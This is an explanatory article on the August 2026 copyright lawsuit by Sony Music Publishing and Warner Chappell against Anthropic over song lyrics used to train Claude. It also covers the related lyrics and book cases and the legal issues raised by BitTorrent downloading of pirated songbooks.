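# Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell v. Anthropic: the August 2026 lawsuit over songs used to train Claude

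## The lawsuit, the parties and Anthropic's response

On 28 August 2026 the music publishing companies of Sony and Warner sued Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude, for copyright infringement. They allege that Anthropic took the lyrics and sheet music of tens of thousands of songs without permission and trained Claude on them, and that Claude reproduces lyrics when users ask for them. They also sued two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, over part of the alleged copying.

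Claude is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by processing a very large amount of existing text. To train one, a company must collect and copy that text, and US copyright law gives the owner of a text control over copying, subject to exceptions. Authors, news outlets and music companies have sued AI developers on that basis. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks such cases, counted this lawsuit as the thirteenth copyright suit against Anthropic.

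Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music filed their 48-page *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, San Jose Division, as case 5:26-cv-09217. The court's stamp on every page is dated 28 August, but some outlets date the filing to 29 August, including ArtistDirect in *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell File $150,000-Per-Song Lawsuit Against Anthropic* (2026). The publishers filed late on the night of Friday the 28th, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property*. It may already have been Saturday on the East Coast, which would explain the second date.

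### The publishers and the defendants

A music publisher acquires rights to songs from songwriters, licenses the songs to others and shares the income with the writers. Its customers include songbook printers and lyrics websites. The publishers in this suit say they have also licensed songs to several AI companies, some of which compete with Anthropic.

In the complaint, "Sony Music Publishing" covers 24 companies and "Warner Chappell Music" covers 11. The Sony companies all have their main offices in New York, and the Warner companies have theirs in Los Angeles. Half of the Sony names contain the letters EMI, and the rest include Jobete Music, Famous Music and three companies called Hipgnosis. The list is probably this long because, when one publisher absorbs another, the older company often keeps its copyrights. Only the owner of a right can sue over it, so each of these companies has to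 join as a plaintiff.

Oppenheim + Zebrak and Pryor Cashman represent Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell. Oppenheim + Zebrak is also lead counsel for Universal, Concord and ABKCO, three music companies that had already sued Anthropic over lyrics, as Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* noted.

Anthropic PBC is a Delaware corporation that Amodei, Mann and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. It released the first public version of Claude in March 2023. Amodei is its chief executive. Mann, whose title is Member of Technical Staff, personally carried out one of the downloads at issue. The publishers list sixteen public Claude models, from Claude 1 to Claude Opus 5 of July 2026, and allege that Anthropic trained all of them, as well as models it has not released, on their lyrics.

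### Songs as written, not as recorded

A commercially released song usually has one copyright for the musical composition, which covers the words and music, and another for the sound recording, which covers a particular performance. Different companies often own the two. Axios pointed out that an AI company can therefore face several lawsuits over the same song.

The publishers are suing over compositions only. They allege that Anthropic copied lyrics from web pages, and lyrics and sheet music from books. Press coverage can obscure this because a song's performer is better known than its publisher. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026), for example, lists "Ain't No Mountain High Enough" as Marvin Gaye and Tammi Terrell's and "Uptown Funk" as Mark Ronson and Bruno Mars'. Nobody in this case claims that Anthropic copied those performances.

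The publishers say they own or control rights in millions of compositions, "in whole or in part", since co-writers may have different publishers. They attach two lists to the complaint. Exhibit A lists hundreds of songs that they say Anthropic downloaded in pirated books, including "Livin' On a Prayer", "Great Balls of Fire" and "Hallelujah". Exhibit B lists tens of thousands that they say Anthropic copied in other ways and used in training. The publishers say every song on both lists is registered with the US Copyright Office, which is generally required before the owner of an American work can sue. They call both lists illustrative and plan to ask the court to let them add songs as they learn more.

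### The rights at stake

Section 106 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 106) reserves six kinds of act to the copyright owner. The publishers rely on four of them:

- reproducing the work in copies, § 106(1);
- preparing derivative works, meaning adaptations of the original, § 106(2);
- distributing copies to the public, § 106(3);
- displaying the work publicly, § 106(5).

They leave out the right of public performance, § 106(4). The last right on the statute's list covers digital transmission of sound recordings, so the owner of a composition could not assert it anyway.

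Each right is separate, and one act can infringe two of them. The first two counts centre on BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol. A person who downloads a file through BitTorrent also uploads pieces of it to others who want the same file. The publishers allege both that the download is an unlawful reproduction and that the simultaneous upload is an unlawful distribution.

### The four counts

The publishers' complaint contains four counts, or separate legal claims, each of which succeeds or fails on its own elements.

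| Count | Act alleged | Defendants | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Direct infringement by torrenting | Downloading pirated books that contain the songs through BitTorrent, and sharing them with other users in the process | Anthropic, Amodei and Mann | Exhibit A |
| II. Contributory infringement by torrenting | Directing and inducing other people at Anthropic to do that downloading and sharing | Amodei and Mann | Exhibit A |
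| III. Direct infringement | Scraping lyrics from websites, downloading them in datasets, scanning them from books, training models on them, and generating copies, adaptations and substitutes | Anthropic | Exhibit B |
| IV. Removal or alteration of copyright management information | Stripping out titles, writers' names and owners' names, and distributing lyrics without them | Anthropic | Exhibit B |

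Direct infringement means doing the unauthorised act oneself. Contributory infringement is liability for someone else's infringement that one intentionally brought about. Copyright management information (CMI) is information that identifies a work, such as its title, author, owner and copyright notice. Count IV rests on 17 U.S.C. § 1202, which forbids removing CMI in certain circumstances, while the other three counts rest on § 106.

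The torrenting counts concern two episodes. The publishers allege that Mann downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis (LibGen), an online collection of pirated books, in June 2021, and that other Anthropic employees downloaded at least two million more from a second collection, Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), in July 2022. Count II accuses Amodei of bringing about both episodes and Mann of bringing about only the second, since he allegedly did the first download himself.

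Amodei and Mann face only these two counts. The publishers do not ask the court to hold either man liable for scraping lyric sites, training Claude, Claude's output or missing copyright notices. The claims against the two men concern the hundreds of songs in Exhibit A, not the tens of thousands in Exhibit B. However, the publishers also want an injunction against further infringement that binds both men by name.

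Count III is by far the largest and the least tidy. The publishers list seven acts under it, from collecting lyrics through training to Claude's answers. They allege that these acts violated four rights, joined by "and/or", but do not say which act violated which right. This is a common way to draft a complaint, and it keeps options open, but the acts raise quite different questions. Copying a lyric sheet into a training set is clearly a reproduction, and the argument there will be over whether the law excuses it. It is much less clear whether Claude infringes anyone's rights by writing a new song "in the style of" a given songwriter, since copyright does not protect style as such.

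Complete Music Update (2026), a music trade publication, observed that copyright suits against AI companies have changed since 2023 in response to the first judgments, and that this one lists piracy first among its counts for that reason.

### Allegations, findings and admissions

A complaint is one side's opening account of a dispute. It sets out the facts the plaintiffs expect to prove, the laws they say the defendants broke and the remedies they want, which here include up to $150,000 per song. No judge checks the facts before the court accepts the document. The publishers speak from personal knowledge about their own affairs and "on information and belief" about everything else, which means they think it is true but did not witness it. Nearly everything the complaint says about what happened inside Anthropic is alleged on information and belief.

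Early rulings do not change this as much as headlines suggest. If a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether the allegations are true. A judge may dismiss a complaint because the law does not forbid the alleged conduct, or because the complaint leaves out a necessary detail, which is why judges often let plaintiffs try again.

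PayAuthors, the site that published *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), sorts AI copyright news by the kind of source behind it and warns that "An allegation is not a finding." A finding is what a court decides after weighing evidence. An admission is a fact that a defendant concedes, often in an answer, which is the defendant's paragraph-by-paragraph reply to the complaint.

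The LibGen download of June 2021 has elements of all three, and it is worth separating them because the publishers' prose runs them together.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an earlier class action by book authors, the court already found that Mann had used BitTorrent to download at least five million copies of books from LibGen and that he knew they "had been pirated". The publishers quote both findings. But *Bartz* was about books, and Mann was not a defendant. Anthropic settled that case for $1.5 billion before any trial. The court in the new case has not yet ruled on how far, if at all, the publishers can hold these defendants to the *Bartz* findings.

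The claim that Amodei approved comes from an admission by Mann, not from Amodei himself. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music report that Mann, in his answer to another music suit, admitted that he had discussed acquiring the LibGen data with Amodei and other colleagues, and that "Dr. Amodei approved". The quotation ends there, and the publishers add in their own words that what he approved was Mann's "torrenting of LibGen". The difference may not matter, but it is the sort of gap a defence lawyer will look for.

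The other claims are still allegations. The publishers say that the LibGen files included hundreds of songbooks and pieces of sheet music containing their songs, that Amodei directed the download as well as approving it, and that both men knew it was illegal. Their evidence includes the pirate libraries' catalogues and messages between Anthropic employees. Some of it looks strong, but no court has weighed it in this case.

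The publishers exaggerate slightly elsewhere in the complaint. They write that the *Bartz* court had "already determined" that Mann downloaded pirated books "containing Music Publishers' works" from a dataset called Books3. The words they quote from the ruling are about his wish to avoid paying for books, and the publishers added the part about their songs. They also open by giving Anthropic a "$2-trillion-dollar valuation", citing a *Forbes* article about a stock-market listing that had not yet happened. Thirty-four pages later they put the company's present value at $965 billion, the figure Anthropic announced in May 2026. No legal claim depends on the valuation, but the discrepancy is a reason to read the complaint as advocacy and to check which words are direct quotations.

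### Anthropic's public statement

Neither side immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment on Monday 31 August, according to the Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026). By the next morning, Anthropic had responded to *Fortune*. Hong reported that the company rejected the allegations and said it would "defend [itself] robustly". A spokesperson called the case "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers" and accused them of "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts". Citing the *Bartz* ruling, the company argues that copying works to train a model like Claude is "a transformative fair use".

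The remark about the lawyers is accurate. Oppenheim + Zebrak brought suits against Anthropic for other publishers in October 2023 and January 2026. The charge of recycling also has some basis, since ChatGPT Is Eating the World found the new complaint "quite similar" to the January one. But the charge is a weak defence. The songs and their owners are different, and a publisher does not lose its rights because another publisher sued first over the same conduct.

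Anthropic's most serious argument is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. A use counts as transformative if it gives the work a new purpose or character. The *Bartz* court called the use of books to train language models transformative, which helps Anthropic with the training allegations in Count III. The ruling helps much less with Counts I and II, because the same court described the company's downloading from pirate libraries as "straightforward piracy but at massive scale". An argument about training also doesn't address Count IV, which alleges that Anthropic removed information from the songs.

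Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the publishers sued. It had announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the registration statement that American regulators require before such a sale. It filed the public version on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic makes the case for fair use in the filing and also warns investors of possible copyright liability on a novel issue. Because Anthropic defends acquiring training data as well as using it, the filing covers more of the publishers' complaint than the company's statement to *Fortune* did.

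Companies going public must disclose material risks and tend to do so generously, so a warning of that kind is not an admission. Anthropic's filing lists 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much of the filing to be repetitive boilerplate. On 10 November Anthropic set a price range for the shares that would raise about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*.

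### Where the case stands

As of early December 2026, there is no public report that any of the three defendants has filed an answer or a motion to dismiss, or that the court has set a schedule. Federal rules normally give a defendant 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if the defendant waives formal delivery, so a response would have been due in the autumn. Parties often agree to extend these deadlines, which seems the most likely explanation, though a defendant may have filed a response that received no coverage.

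It is also uncertain which judge will hear the case. Daily Journal's *Music publishers accuse Anthropic of pirating lyrics to train Claude* (2026) ran with a photograph of Judge Edward M. Chen, which suggests that the court first assigned the case to him. ChatGPT Is Eating the World predicted that it would move to Judge Eumi K. Lee, who already has three other music publishers' suits against Anthropic. That prediction was sensible because the complaints overlap heavily and courts prefer not to have two judges deciding the same questions about the same downloads.

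Those other suits give the best indication of what Anthropic will do next. On 13 October it asked Judge Lee to dismiss two of the music company BMG's claims, one over lyrics in the answers of newer Claude models and the other over copyright management information. It did not ask for dismissal of BMG's claims over copying for training, PayAuthors reported. The hearing is set for 24 February 2027. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November a California federal judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei in the January suit over more than 20,000 songs, but gave permission to rewrite the claims and file them again. The Sony and Warner publishers had filed their similar complaint about ten weeks before that ruling.

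## The other cases over lyrics and books used to train Claude

By the time Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued, Anthropic had been in court over song lyrics for almost three years. Four music suits against it were already under way, and it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books. The two publishers took much of their evidence, the outline of their complaint and some of its sentences from those cases.

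### Concord I

Universal Music Publishing Group, Concord Music Group and ABKCO Music brought the first music suit on 18 October 2023 in Nashville, where Concord has its head office. Their original complaint named only Anthropic as a defendant. Lawyers call the case *Concord I*, because the same companies later sued again. It concerns 499 songs, which press reports usually round to 500.

The Concord plaintiffs accused Anthropic of direct infringement and of removing CMI. They also accused it of contributory and vicarious infringement, which would make it liable for infringement by Claude's users. Vicarious infringement applies to someone who profits from another person's infringement and has the power to stop it.

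The case spent eight months in Tennessee. The docket in Justia's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* shows that Judge Waverly Crenshaw issued an opinion on 24 June 2024 and that the case reached the Northern District of California two days later. Judge Eumi Lee took it over. All the later music plaintiffs filed in Northern California, where Anthropic has its headquarters and cannot object to the location.

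Judge Lee's first two important rulings came a day apart in March 2025, and Anthropic won both. The Concord plaintiffs had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while a case continues. The two sides settled half of that request when Anthropic agreed to keep the existing guardrails on its current models, which are measures meant to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted text. That left the question of whether Anthropic could keep using the lyrics for training.

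Judge Lee refused to order Anthropic to restrict its training data at that stage, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* explained. *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the rulings by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, gives two reasons. The proposed order was too broad, since it could have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, including ones the plaintiffs had not yet acquired, and Anthropic had no clear way to tell which songs it covered. The Concord plaintiffs had also failed to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later put right. They had no evidence of lost deals or worse terms in their existing licensing business, and their predictions about a future market for AI training licences were speculative. Judge Lee did not decide whether the training was lawful.

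The next day she dismissed the contributory, vicarious and CMI claims with leave to amend, so the Concord plaintiffs could rewrite and refile them. They had alleged that users "might" ask Claude for lyrics, without identifying any user who had. At the hearing they appeared to concede that they or their investigators had written at least some of the prompts in their examples. The CMI claim failed partly because they had acknowledged that Claude sometimes credits the songwriter, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate removal of every credit. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the direct infringement claim, so it continued.

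On 6 October 2025 Judge Lee let all three rewritten claims proceed in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). The Concord plaintiffs now alleged that Anthropic's guardrails detected requests for lyrics and notified the company each time, so Anthropic knew which users were infringing. The same guardrails had helped Anthropic avoid an injunction in March.

Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* quotes the judge as writing that "Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement by Claude users". Her sentence begins "Based on these allegations", and she was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, so it is not a finding that Anthropic had this knowledge.

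Both sides in *Concord I* have since asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where the important facts are not in dispute, and Judge Lee heard argument on fair use on 30 October 2026, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No decision had been publicly reported by early December.

### Bartz and the $1.5 billion settlement

The book case moved faster. Andrea Bartz and two other authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024, ten months after the Concord plaintiffs. Judge William Alsup, of the same California court, made two rulings in the summer of 2025:

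- In June he held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic's keeping a library of pirated ones.
- In July he let the authors represent a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi.

The July ruling expanded a dispute between three authors and Anthropic to cover hundreds of thousands of books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle, as IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic Alleging Mass Torrenting* (2026) recounts. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

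A judge has to approve a class settlement because it releases the claims of people who took no part in negotiating it. Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval later that September, which allowed the parties to notify the class. Final approval can follow once class members have had a chance to claim money, object or opt out.

The settlement spared Anthropic a trial on damages. It also meant that no appeal court would review Judge Alsup's reasoning in that case, so his rulings remain those of a single trial judge. *Bartz* was useful to the music companies because the authors' lawyers had obtained internal messages, planning documents and Mann's sworn testimony, and much of this evidence became public.

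### Why the Concord plaintiffs sued twice

The Concord plaintiffs say they learned from *Bartz*, in July 2025, that Anthropic had used BitTorrent to download pirated books. They believed some of those were songbooks containing their songs. On 11 August they asked Judge Lee for permission to add claims about the downloads to *Concord I*, along with claims that Anthropic had distributed the songs by uploading them.

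Each side blamed the other for the delay. The Concord plaintiffs said Anthropic had concealed the downloads during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Anthropic answered that the plaintiffs had had enough time to learn of the downloads through ordinary discovery, and that the new claims would "fundamentally transform" the case. In a September reply, which Bloomberg Law covered in *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025), the plaintiffs warned that they would file a separate lawsuit if they lost.

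On 8 October, two days after reviving the publishers' other claims, Judge Lee refused to let them add piracy claims. Her written order refers to reasons she gave in court but does not repeat them, as PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026) notes. Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*, citing a Bloomberg Law reporter's account of the hearing, reports that she found the amendment inappropriate because the publishers had failed to investigate the piracy allegations. So she refused because of how they had conducted the case, and did not rule that the downloads were lawful.

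On 28 January 2026 the Concord plaintiffs filed the second lawsuit they had threatened, *Concord II*, against Anthropic, Amodei and Mann. The complaint lists 714 songs that they say Anthropic torrented and 20,517 that they say it copied in other ways to train newer Claude models. That is more than forty times as many songs as in *Concord I*. Nearly all of the increase comes from the training claims, which the plaintiffs might have brought anyway as Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic's victory in October 2025 may have done little to enlarge the case.

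In March 2026 Anthropic asked Judge Lee to pause the second suit until she had resolved the main issues in the first. Anthropic said the new case repeated "the same infringement theories already being litigated" and added a claim about illegal downloads, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026). It had previously kept the downloads out of *Concord I* by arguing that they were unrelated to that case. The two positions are compatible, since the earlier argument was about torrenting and the pause request was mainly about training and Claude's answers. But the pause would have made the torrenting claims wait for a case from which Anthropic had excluded them.

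The second suit was active by August. Mann filed an answer to the complaint. Amodei asked Judge Lee to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him, but not the contributory claim. Anthropic sought dismissal of the CMI claim and of the part of the direct infringement claim based on Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026).

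Parts of *Concord II* should still be pending after the order of 4 November. Neither Anthropic nor Amodei had asked the judge to dismiss the torrenting claim against Anthropic, the training claim, or the contributory claim against Amodei, and Mann had not joined their motions. Law360 made the dismissal sound broader when it summarised the order as tossing the claims that Anthropic and Amodei "ripped off lyrics from over 20,000 songs".

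### BMG, Round Hill and Reservoir

BMG, which describes itself as the fourth-largest music company in the world, sued on 17 March 2026 over 493 songs. It had sent Anthropic a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025 and says it received no reply. BMG's complaint makes many of the same claims as the two *Concord* cases, including claims over torrenting and liability for users' infringement, but does not name Amodei or Mann as defendants. BMG also has different lawyers, Manatt, Phelps & Phillips. BMG and Concord expected to complete a merger in the last quarter of 2026, so BMG may not remain separate from the Concord plaintiffs.

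Round Hill Music, an independent company, followed on 17 August, eleven days before Sony and Warner. It lists 500 songs as a sample and plans to expand the case to "potentially ten thousand or more". It filed a similar suit the same day against Suno, whose AI generates music. Round Hill says it will not settle either case, though saying so can be a way to get a larger settlement. It hired Richard Busch, who represented Marvin Gaye's family in their successful suit over "Blurred Lines". Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece* reports that the company deliberately chose a trial lawyer over a settlement negotiator.

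A sixth music suit followed the Sony and Warner suit. On 22 October, Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* reported a complaint by a "music holdings company". This is almost certainly Reservoir Media, an independent publisher that sued with two British affiliates on 21 October. Reservoir lists 853 songs, including works by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026).

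Round Hill and Reservoir, unlike the larger companies, accuse Anthropic of circumvention under 17 U.S.C. § 1201, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A circumvention claim concerns how a company gained access to the material, so it may succeed even if a court decides that the later copying was fair use. No court in these cases has decided whether Anthropic bypassed anything that counts as an access control.

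| Case | Filed | Songs listed | Defendants | Main claims | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord I* (Universal, Concord, ABKCO) | 18 October 2023 | 499 | Anthropic | Direct, contributory and vicarious infringement; CMI | Fair use argued on 30 October; no reported ruling |
| *Concord II* (same companies) | 28 January 2026 | 714 torrented; 20,517 copied in other ways | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | Direct and contributory infringement, including torrenting; CMI | Some claims dismissed on 4 November with leave to amend |
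| BMG | 17 March 2026 | 493 | Anthropic | Direct, contributory and vicarious infringement; CMI | Hearing on partial dismissal set for 24 February 2027 |
| Round Hill | 17 August 2026 | 500, as a sample | Anthropic | Direct infringement; circumvention; CMI | Anthropic has asked for a transfer to Judge Lee; no reported outcome |
| Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell | 28 August 2026 | Hundreds torrented; tens of thousands copied in other ways | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | Direct and contributory infringement by torrenting; direct infringement; CMI | No reported response |
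| Reservoir | 21 October 2026 | 853 | Anthropic | Direct infringement; circumvention; CMI | No reported response |

### What Sony and Warner took from Concord II

Only *Concord II* and the Sony and Warner suit name Amodei and Mann. The same law firm leads both suits, and both complaints are 48 pages long and divide their songs between an Exhibit A and an Exhibit B in the same way. Both begin with piracy before turning to training, and both allege that each pirated work was "likely shared thousands if not tens of thousands of times". This was an estimate when the *Concord II* plaintiffs made it in January, and Sony and Warner offer no new data for it in August.

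The Concord plaintiffs and the publishers both claim at least one song, "Eye of the Tiger," presumably because different companies control different shares of it. The six suits may therefore cover fewer songs than the sum of their lists.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music did have some newer material. They quote Mann's admission about Amodei's approval from the answer he had filed in *Concord II* only weeks before, but they also rely heavily on messages and testimony from *Bartz*. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* reports that Round Hill similarly cites *Bartz* for its account of the piracy and *Concord II* for the allegation that Anthropic had hidden it. This borrowing is legitimate, and sensible for a plaintiff that has not yet had any discovery of its own. But several complaints may rest on one document, so the number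 of companies making an allegation is poor evidence that it is true.

The August complaint also differs from the January one in its legal claims. The Concord plaintiffs originally claimed that Anthropic was contributorily and vicariously liable for infringement by Claude's users. Sony and Warner don't make those claims and instead treat Claude's answers as infringement by Anthropic itself, so they don't have to show what particular users did and what Anthropic knew about it. The first version of the claims over users' infringement in *Concord I* failed because of that requirement.

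Their case also covers earlier models than *Concord II* does. The Concord plaintiffs had already sued over early versions of Claude, so they aimed *Concord II* at later ones. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell had never sued Anthropic before, and their complaint covers every model since Claude 1.

That could raise a timing problem. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Anthropic downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi more than three years before August 2026. Federal courts in California generally count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. The Concord plaintiffs date their discovery to July 2025. Sony and Warner are better placed than the Concord plaintiffs to claim a similarly late date, because they had no lawsuit against Anthropic in which to demand its records. Judge Lee's criticism of the Concord plaintiffs for failing to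 investigate would not automatically apply to Sony and Warner.

### Coordination before one judge

Under the Northern District of California's rules, a judge may treat two cases as related if they concern "substantially the same parties, property, transaction, or event" and if separate judges would probably duplicate a great deal of work or reach conflicting results. Judge Lee has already treated BMG's case as related to the two *Concord* suits.

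On 25 August Anthropic asked Judge Lee to add Round Hill's case, which had gone to Judge Charles Breyer, to the three she already had. Round Hill instead wanted the court to pair the case with Round Hill's suit against Suno. Anthropic replied that the claims were "virtually identical" to those before Judge Lee, and that most of the discovery would be about how it trains its models, not about individual songs. It counted 22,223 works in Judge Lee's three cases, which equals the sum of the lists in *Concord I*, *Concord II* and BMG's complaint.

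Sony and Warner sued three days later, and nearly everything in Anthropic's motion applies to their case too. Anthropic even argued that it was "of no matter" that *Concord II* named two executives as defendants. It would have difficulty telling the court that the Sony and Warner suit belongs elsewhere.

If the cases were related, Judge Lee could set a common schedule, have the lawyers question each witness once for all the cases, and hear similar motions together. Each case would still keep its own plaintiffs, songs and judgment. She scheduled a conference for 2 September to discuss coordinating the three she had. The strong practical argument for coordination is that it could avoid repeating the same disputes in six separate cases. In October 2025 the magistrate judge supervising discovery in *Concord I*, Susan van Keulen, had five disputes in front of her and eight more on the way, and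 threatened to sanction both sides.

The publishers would get a judge who knows the technology and has already allowed similar claims to proceed. They would also be affected by any mistakes she makes and by arguments that other companies' lawyers have already lost. For Anthropic, a single judge means lower costs and consistent rulings, but a bad ruling on fair use would probably affect every case in the group. The company could also repeat its request to pause later suits while *Concord I* goes ahead, which would make Sony and Warner wait for a case that began almost three years before theirs.

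None of Judge Lee's rulings in the other cases would bind her in this one. A federal trial judge must follow the Supreme Court and the regional appeals court, which for California is the Ninth Circuit. Decisions by other trial judges, or by the same judge in a different case, are only persuasive. These include Judge Alsup's fair use ruling and another judge's ruling in a case that authors brought against Meta. According to Complete Music Update, the judge in the Meta case accepted fair use but suggested that the authors could have won with better evidence of harm to their market.

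In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims in *Doe v. GitHub* that an AI coding model removed copyright management information. Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision the next day, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). She must follow it wherever the facts are close enough, and the two sides will probably disagree about whether they are.

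Under a doctrine called issue preclusion, a trial court's decision may prevent a party that fully litigated a question and lost from arguing it again, even against a new opponent. *Bartz* is an awkward basis for this because it settled and neither founder was a party. A final judgment in *Concord I* would be a better one. If Anthropic loses there, Sony and Warner can ask the court to hold it to the result. If Anthropic wins, it normally cannot hold them to the decision, because they had no part in that case.

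## Downloading songbooks through BitTorrent

The publishers' first two counts concern books that Anthropic downloaded in 2021 and 2022, before it released Claude to the public. The publishers have better evidence for these counts than for the rest of their case, and an earlier ruling helps them more here. Their main difficulty is the three-year time limit for filing suit.

### How BitTorrent shares a file

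An ordinary download comes from a single source, usually a company's server. With BitTorrent, the people who want a file get it from one another. Each person's program does roughly the following:

1. It opens a small "torrent" file, which lists the files on offer and divides their contents into numbered pieces. The torrent file also contains a short digital fingerprint of each piece.
2. It finds other computers that have or want the same files. These computers are called peers, and together they form a swarm.
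3. It requests different pieces from different peers, usually starting with the pieces that the fewest peers hold.
4. It checks each piece against its fingerprint and throws away any that don't match.
5. It announces which pieces it now holds and sends them to peers that request them, while it is still downloading the rest.
6. Once it has every piece, it has the complete files. It keeps uploading, which users call seeding, until someone stops it.

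A popular file downloads faster because every new peer adds upload capacity. Programs also tend to favour peers that upload to them in return. But a user can restrict uploading in the settings, sometimes to almost nothing, and can stop seeding as soon as the download finishes.

The publishers allege distribution as well as reproduction because of the fifth step. Distribution is harder to excuse because, while Anthropic can argue that it copied books to train a model, sending a songbook to somebody else does not help train it.

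The second violation would not double the statutory damages, because a copyright owner gets a single award for each work, however many times the defendant infringed it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II* (2025) made this point when the Concord plaintiffs tried to add similar claims to their first suit.

### What would prove an upload

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music infer the uploading from "the two-way nature of the BitTorrent protocol". They don't cite a log of uploaded data or identify anyone who received a songbook from Anthropic. BMG (2026) also alleges that Anthropic shared pirated works with the public while torrenting them.

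That inference is probably enough for a complaint, but the publishers would need more at trial. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007) that distribution means actually disseminating a copy. The publishers would therefore want the BitTorrent program's settings, its count of uploaded data, and any surviving records of network traffic. They allege that Mann posted a screenshot of his torrenting for colleagues on Slack. Many BitTorrent programs display upload totals next to download totals, so the screenshot could be strong evidence for either side.

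Even a record of heavy uploading might not show which books Anthropic sent. A torrent can contain many books, and each peer may have taken only some of the pieces from Anthropic. The publishers would have to connect the uploads to the songbooks behind Exhibit A, or persuade a jury that Anthropic uploaded so much that it very likely sent those songbooks.

The publishers estimate that each pirated work was shared thousands of times or more, but Anthropic is unlikely to have uploaded that many copies itself. Every piece that one peer downloads is uploaded by another, so the average peer cannot upload more than it downloads. If a book takes up ten megabytes, five million books take up 50 terabytes, and uploading each of them a thousand times would mean sending 50 petabytes from a machine whose disk Mann worried about filling. The publishers may instead mean the number of times each file was shared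 among all its users, which is much more plausible but includes copies that Anthropic had nothing to do with.

Courts have said little about uploading by AI companies. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* relied only on the right of reproduction, so Judge Alsup did not have to decide whether Anthropic distributed anything. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta said it had taken precautions against seeding, and the authors suing it replied that BitTorrent also uploads during the download. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training in June 2025 but left the distribution claim for later.

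### The downloads of 2021 and 2022

Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's downloads in two rulings, the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) and, a month later, the *Order on Class Certification* (2025). In early 2021, Mann downloaded a pirated collection called Books3. The government was closing down centralised pirate libraries at the time, so in June he used BitTorrent to copy at least five million books from decentralised copies of LibGen, a larger pirated collection. He set up a program to pause the download if his disk filled up.

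PiLiMi became available in 2022 with about seven million books. It shared origins with LibGen, and Anthropic's engineers compared the two collections to avoid duplicates. In July they torrented only the books missing from LibGen, at least two million of them. The files from both libraries were complete ebooks or scans, and Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic knew they were pirated.

These numbers are Judge Alsup's counts of copies, and some titles appeared more than once. The publishers often summarize the numbers as "seven million books". When Anthropic estimated its possible damages in *Bartz*, it assumed five million distinct works.

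Judge Alsup's orders do not mention songbooks, and they don't settle every point on which the publishers might want to rely. He wrote the fair use order in response to Anthropic's request for summary judgment, so he had to draw inferences in the authors' favour, and he expressly held gaps in the record against Anthropic. The class order decided only whether the authors could sue as a group. He left damages and wilfulness (whether Anthropic knowingly or recklessly broke the law) for a trial, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) noted.

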